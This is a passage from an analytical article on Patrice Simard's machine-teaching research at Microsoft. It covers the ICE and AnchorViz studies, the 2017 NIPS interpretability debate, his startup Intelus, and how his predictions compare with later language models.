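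| Category | Hours | Labels | Dictionaries and other features | Recall, ICE | Recall, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 6.9 | 767 | 68 | 90% | 93% |
| Mathematics | 5.4 | 588 | 66 | 31% | 50% |
| Video games | 2.6 | 406 | 32 | 43% | 82% |

The cooking result is impressive, with nearly the same recall from less than 1/400 of the labels. The other two are far behind. When Simard and colleagues kept the teachers' labels but replaced their dictionaries with the 10,000 words and phrases, the models improved. So the test supports letting people choose which pages to label, but counts against the features they wrote. The person teaching "video games", for example, did not know that players call their teams clans, and the model missed pages about them. The categories tested, which made up between 1.7% and 8% of pages, were also much more common than the ones ICE was designed for.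 Someone at Microsoft outside the team, without machine learning expertise, used ICE to build a classifier that recognises compliments to Cortana, the company's voice assistant, in 135 minutes. The paper calls its precision high but gives no figure.

Dictionaries also fail because they match words literally. A list of months includes "may", so it also matches the "may" in "as you may know". Jandot, Simard and colleagues made dictionaries sensitive to context in *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (2016). Their program finds the dictionary's words in a large body of unlabelled text and learns which words tend to surround them. For each word position in a document, it then estimates the probability that a dictionary word would appear there, and counts the positions that score above a threshold. A "may" in a list of dates scored almost 1, and one in "as you may" scored 0.0018.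 When the program was given only January, February and March, its next eight suggestions were all months.

The authors wrote 27 dictionaries for health pages in 2.4 hours and 24 for music pages in 1.7 hours, then trained each type of model on 300 labelled pages. The table gives the chance that a model scores a random page from the category higher than a random page from outside it.

| Features | Health | Music |
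|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Plain dictionaries | 86.4% | 94.1% |
| Context-sensitive dictionaries | 95.1% | 96.7% |

The individual-word model was still slightly more accurate, by 0.2 points on health and 0.3 on music. But accuracy is not very informative here, because a model that always answered "no" would be right on about 96% of the pages. The context-sensitive dictionaries did well even though the authors had picked the training pages to suit the individual-word model. However, their lead over plain dictionaries came from what the program learned from unlabelled text, not from extra information given by the teacher.

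### The AnchorViz studies

The group built AnchorViz to try to solve the hard step in the loop, finding the model's errors on pages that nobody has labelled. It shows pages as points inside a circle. The user places "anchors" on the rim, each standing for a concept such as "restaurant menu", and the points move towards the anchors they resemble. If the model classifies a page as a recipe but the page sits near "restaurant menu", the classification is probably wrong. Such a page may also reveal a concept the user hadn't thought of, such as catering.

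For *AnchorViz* (2018), Chen, Suh and colleagues gave 16 employees of a large software company 20 minutes each to find the mistakes of a classifier for cooking pages. The researchers had removed 25 of the classifier's 37 features to give it blind spots. It labeled every training page correctly, but only 75.8% of test pages. The researchers compared the participants with automatic methods, including uncertainty sampling, which picks the pages whose predicted labels are least certain. Of the pages it picked, 47.8% were mislabeled, but only 8.7% were still mislabeled after being added to the training set. Errors that persist in this way are the useful ones for a teacher, because they expose a missing feature. All but one of the participants found them at a higher rate than any automatic method.

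However, when the researchers restored the 37 features and retrained the classifier on the pages found, only three participants did better than random sampling. The study also had no group searching without AnchorViz, so the results may owe more to human judgement than to the tool. Chen and colleagues had planned a controlled comparison with uncertainty sampling but dropped it after the pilot because learning the tool and the task took too long.

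Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) did run such a comparison in *AnchorViz*. Fourteen other employees each built two classifiers from scratch in 20 minutes apiece, one with AnchorViz and one with uncertainty sampling and keyword search. The classifiers had to identify newsgroup messages from 1993 about cars or gun politics. People used an average of 25 labels for cars with AnchorViz and 36 with the alternative, and 27 and 48 for guns. Accuracy was almost the same, at 79% with either interface for cars, and 69% with AnchorViz and 68% with the alternative for guns. Eight participants preferred AnchorViz, two preferred the alternative and four had no preference. The sample was too small to test whether the differences between the interfaces were statistically significant.

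People using AnchorViz gave fewer labels, which the researchers present as a saving, but everyone had the same 20 minutes, so AnchorViz users spent longer on each label and ended up with about the same accuracy. They did reach that accuracy sooner on cars. This is a modest gain at best by the group's own standard, the teacher's productivity. The features participants wrote are a better sign, because when the researchers trained models on them with all the available labels, the features for guns written with AnchorViz gave 6.7% higher accuracy. The system also told participants the correct label whenever they chose the wrong one, which real teachers can't count on.

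### Scarce teachers and expert systems

These tests show that the methods can work for experienced users, but they do not show whether people without machine learning training can teach a machine, which is what the group promised. The developers themselves tested ICE and the dictionaries, and every AnchorViz participant had at least taken courses in machine learning or knew the basics of classifiers.

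Simard's interviewer objected that teachers cost more per hour than labellers. He replied that programmers were once scarce specialists too, and that better tools had let many more people program. He conceded that "not all humans are good teachers" and that teaching a machine takes some education. His comparison with programming suggests that it may take a lot. The 2017 paper estimates that students need 6 to 12 months of programming before they can take on Tetris, because decomposition is hard to learn. If teaching a machine is similar, the tens of millions of domain experts would need considerable training before they could do it.

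Work outside Microsoft lends some support to both sides. Zhou (2022), in *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching*, had 12 people with no background in AI teach a model to recognise objects by holding them up or pointing at them in front of a camera. They took 104 seconds on average, against 1,483 when they also had to outline the objects by hand, and accuracy was about the same. So beginners can teach a simple visual concept if the tool requires little work. But Zhou notes that users often have no idea how to teach effectively, for instance when a model has misunderstood a concept. Simard's loop depends on the teacher working out what went wrong in such cases.

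Simard raised the other objection himself when the interviewer asked what could go wrong. Thirty years earlier, AI researchers had built expert systems, huge collections of hand-written rules that had failed. He blamed the failure on the lack of a good way to break problems into simple parts. In his view, expert systems used only features, deep learning uses almost only labels, and machine teaching belongs in between. He firmly believed in the approach but admitted he worried about leading people in the wrong direction.

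His reply identifies a real difference. In an expert system, people had to get the rules right, whereas in machine teaching the labels determine how much weight each feature gets, and errors on labelled examples show the teacher what is missing. But the missing "clans" in the ICE test are an example of the old problem of experts leaving things out. Decomposition, the most important part of his answer, remained untested. In these studies people wrote lists of words or looked for errors, and the papers report no trial in which a teacher built a complex concept from sub-models.

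## The interpretability debate, Intelus and how his claims have fared

In machine teaching, people build a model from parts they can name. A deep network forms its own features, and it can be very accurate even when nobody knows what it relies on. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. In December 2017, Simard helped run a symposium on the subject at NIPS, the machine learning conference, and took part in its debate.

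### The NIPS symposium

The symposium took place on 7 December in Long Beach, California. Simard organised it with Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, William Herlands and Rich Caruana, a colleague at Microsoft Research. The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* by Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017), list 25 papers, on subjects as different as plant stress and the Amazon catalogue. Greydanus (2017), who attended, put the audience at more than 3,000.

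In the abstract for NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* event, the organisers gave a practical reason for holding it: makers of self-driving cars need to understand their models' rare but serious mistakes. They also gave a scientific reason, that a model that predicts crime is more useful if people can see what it has learned, for instance about how clusters of crimes affect later ones. They listed machine teaching among the relevant fields. The speakers included Bernhard Schölkopf on causality, Victoria Krakovna on AI safety and Jerry Zhu, who defines machine teaching differently from Simard, on finding faults in the machine learning process.

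At the 2017 NIPS conference, Simard, Yann LeCun, Rich Caruana and Kilian Weinberger debated whether machine learning needs interpretability. LeCun, Simard's old colleague from Bell Labs and by then at Facebook, argued that it does not. NIPS's official listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), misspells LeCun's name and omits Weinberger. *NIPS 2017* (2017), a list of the conference's talks by hindupuravinash on GitHub, names him.

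### Reading a model or testing it

Caruana (2017) had made the case for interpretability that February in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, arguing that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to understand, which can make them dangerous in medicine. His best-known example, which he also used in the debate, comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals treated them more urgently, so a model trained on such records learns that asthma is a sign of low risk. If doctors used the model to decide who could safely go home, they would send away some of the patients who most needed treatment.

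LeCun argued that testing is what matters in the end. New drugs go through trials in stages, starting with animals, and researchers stop a trial if too many patients die. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On the asthma case he conceded only that testers have to be careful. He also prefers accurate models to interpretable ones, and this preference can be humane. If an opaque model misjudges 10 patients in 1,000 and an interpretable one misjudges 30, insisting on the interpretable model means 20 more mistakes. People who share LeCun's view often add that society already trusts doctors and judges, whose thinking nobody can inspect directly either. The usual reply is that doctors and judges can at least give reasons, which others can check against what they know.

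The asthma case is a bigger problem for LeCun's argument than he allowed. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the error, because the pattern holds in those records too. A staged trial, in which doctors act on the model's advice and see what happens, could expose it, but only if someone thought to check the asthma patients separately or enough of them came to harm for the problem to show. Someone who can read the model can spot the danger before the trial begins. This is a strong argument for interpretability in medicine, but a much weaker one for tasks like ranking advertisements, where mistakes do little harm and tests are quick.

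A related argument ran through the rest of the conference. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for earlier work, said that machine learning had become alchemy, as Synced (2017) reported. He thought researchers spent too much effort on raising scores and too little on finding out why their methods worked. Simard had a similar complaint about conferences, although his remedy was better teaching rather than better theory. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but pointed out that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. This is a good defence of using methods that nobody can yet explain, but it does less to justify relying on a particular trained model, which may have learned something false even if the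 theory behind it is perfect.

### Simard's view of deep learning

In May 2019, Simard told Microsoft Research that deep learning was "sort of kind of all labels, no features". He thought it also lacked decomposition and was so complex that "we don't understand what's going on inside". He still considered it far more successful than the expert systems of thirty years earlier.

In one of his examples of what can go wrong with labels alone, a teacher shows someone how to choose a car by walking round a car park and pointing out good cars and bad ones. The learner might decide that a good car is one whose number plate has an even second digit, and this rule might fit every example. People avoid the problem by telling each other what to look at, such as the price, the crash tests and the fuel consumption. LeCun's remedy would work well here, because a few more cars would soon expose the number-plate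 rule, but the same kind of check would not expose the asthma pattern.

Simard's answer to opaque models was to build them differently from the start. His group's tests suggest that this can hurt performance, since the hand-written features in ICE did worse than ordinary words and phrases with the same labels. The later context-sensitive dictionaries ranked pages better than individual words did, so features that people can name don't have to be worse. But a program determines when each dictionary applies, and that part is harder to read than a plain list.

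His remark about not understanding deep networks now needs some qualification. By 2026 researchers could find parts of a language model that respond to recognisable concepts and trace some of the steps behind particular outputs. They still could not fully explain how any large model works.

Simard said he worried that he might be leading people the wrong way with his alternative, calling this "something that always keeps me up at night".

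### Leaving Microsoft for Intelus

In the same interview he was confident that his team could go on innovating while delivering value "almost anywhere in the company". Eighteen months later, in November 2020, he was a founder of Intelus, a Seattle startup. GeekWire attributes his departure to Microsoft's decision to "double-down on deep learning instead", but does not quote Simard giving that reason.

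Simard founded Intelus with two former Microsoft colleagues, Gary Flake and Riham Mansour, and with Amit Mital, a Seattle technology veteran. Simard became chief executive and Mansour chief product officer, while Flake sat on the board and advised. By late 2021 Mital had left for a cybersecurity post at the White House. About 15 people then worked for Intelus, seven of them full-time employees, and Simard was funding the company himself.

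Intelus's product, Duet, went into open beta in late 2021. It ran in the cloud and let people build models that classify text or extract details from it, without writing code. According to IDM's *Intelus Hosts Open Beta for No-Code Automation Platform*, users could label documents, write features or choose ready-made ones from a library, and edit the schema. They could also save a model together with its data, labels and features, test different versions, and run one on live text such as customer emails. Full reuse of features and models as building blocks was due in the first half of 2022.

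This is close to what Simard had proposed at Microsoft. Saving everything together was his remedy for "ML litter", abandoned models that nobody can reproduce, and reusable models make decomposition easier. Like PICL, Duet began with text only, although he planned to extend it to images and signals. Its first intended customers were developers, followed later by technology enthusiasts and office workers, so the product did not start with the people who had the most to gain from machine teaching.

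At the launch, Simard complained that organisations had been "at the mercy of specialists" for a decade, and Flake promised that Duet would democratise machine learning. Simard had at first used the word "democratise" himself, but by 2019 he no longer liked it. He told Microsoft Research that everyone wanted to democratise and that he wanted something more ambitious. A programmer asked for a new function can say in advance that it is possible and roughly how long it will take, even if the estimate is out by a factor of three. Simard wanted teachers to be able to make the same kind of promise. Intelus advertised models built quickly and at a fraction of the usual cost but offered no supporting test results, so there is little evidence of how close Duet came to that goal.

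In February 2022 Intelus announced that it had joined NVIDIA Inception, a support programme for startups, and that Duet used an NVIDIA graphics processor to create features. The announcement listed 15 employees and named Simard as chief executive. No later record of his position has turned up.

### Writing a book from a scenario

Two claims Simard made in 2019 are worth comparing with the language models of 2025 and 2026. The first was that some tasks can't be learned from labelled examples alone. He compared many machine learning experts to behaviourists, who believed that stimulus and response could teach anything. He said that enough labels and computing power can take one very far, but "there are tasks that you will never be able to do". His example was writing a book from a scenario. Even with buildings full of scenarios, each paired with a good book or with garbage, he argued, a machine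 would not learn to do this, because the space of possible functions is so large, and the good ones so rare, that finding one would take longer than the age of the universe. People can write books, in his account, because they first learn about words, sentences, paragraphs and characters, and each skill narrows the search for the next.

Language models can now turn a short scenario into a coherent, book-length story. The quality of these books is debatable, but Simard had set a modest standard by saying that everyone in his building at Microsoft could do the task.

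Whether this refutes him depends on what counts as a labelled pair. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of existing text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. (Models really work with word fragments, but the principle is the same.) The probability of a whole book then breaks up into a product:

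P(book | scenario) = P(word 1 | scenario) × P(word 2 | scenario, word 1) × …

Each factor is a small prediction problem with a known answer. A collection of 1,000 books, each 100,000 words long, provides 1,000 examples in Simard's version of the task and 100 million in pretraining.

In the same interview, Simard counted clicks on advertisements as labels, although computers collect them automatically. The next word in a text is a label in the same sense, so he can't easily object that it doesn't count because nobody wrote it to teach. Pretraining is therefore strong evidence against his broad claim that pairs of inputs and labels could never teach this task. His narrower example, in which each label applies to an entire book, remains untested.

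Simard's explanation has held up better than his prediction. Predicting one word at a time is a decomposition, and a model that does it well has to learn grammar, then something about characters and plots. People who want a long story also often have the model outline it first, then draft it chapter by chapter. But the decomposition into single words is the same for every subject, and no teacher has to identify the skills or put them in order. After pretraining, developers use example answers and human ratings to make models follow instructions. This is closer to teaching, but by then the models already have most of their ability to write.

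The argument about the size of the search was also weaker than it sounded, because the number of bad functions is a poor measure of how hard it is to learn a good one. Simard's earlier work with digits shows this. Even if every pixel in a 29-by-29 image were only black or white, there would be 2⁸⁴¹ possible images, and 60,000 labelled examples cover almost none of them. A vast number of functions fit those examples and fail on new digits. Yet even the plain, fully connected network in his 2003 paper misclassified very few new digits. Gradient descent does not try functions one after another, and in practice it tends to find ones that generalise.

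### Instructions in place of labels

Simard's other claim, about the instructions that companies write for labellers, has fared much better. "Imagine now that the labeling directives could be inputted directly into the system," he said.

This is almost what people do when they prompt a language model. A teacher who wants to find gardening pages can describe what counts as one, add that visitor pages for botanical gardens do not, and have the model sort the pages. Changing the definition takes one sentence and no relabelling. The model can also fill in some of what the teacher forgets. A model trained on much of the web could very probably supply the "clans" that the ICE teacher missed.

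Simard expected people to instruct machines through a special teaching language made up of features, schemas and other constraints, though he admitted that "I'm not sure we yet know what language it will be". It turned out to be ordinary language. He had also argued that custom problems require extracting knowledge from a teacher, because the data for them do not exist. He was right that such problems would need instructions from people. But machines can follow those instructions because they are pretrained on huge amounts of general text, so the deep learning he had wanted to move away from largely achieved the goal he set for machine teaching.

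Prompting also lacks some of what he wanted. In his teaching loop, an error on a training example means that a label is wrong or a feature is missing, so the teacher knows what to look for. When a prompted model makes a mistake, the instruction may have been unclear or the model may have failed to follow it, and the teacher often can't tell which. Prompting also takes more computation. ICE could scan its scores for millions of pages almost instantly, whereas a large language model has to process the text of every page. One way round this is to have the language model label a few thousand pages and train a small classifier on them, but this brings back the labels and the middleman, with the language model now in that role.

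His advice on version control also applies to prompts. A prompt is short, and a person wrote it for a purpose, so it is the kind of material he thought teams should save. But saving the prompt is not enough to reproduce the results if the company that runs the language model replaces that model.
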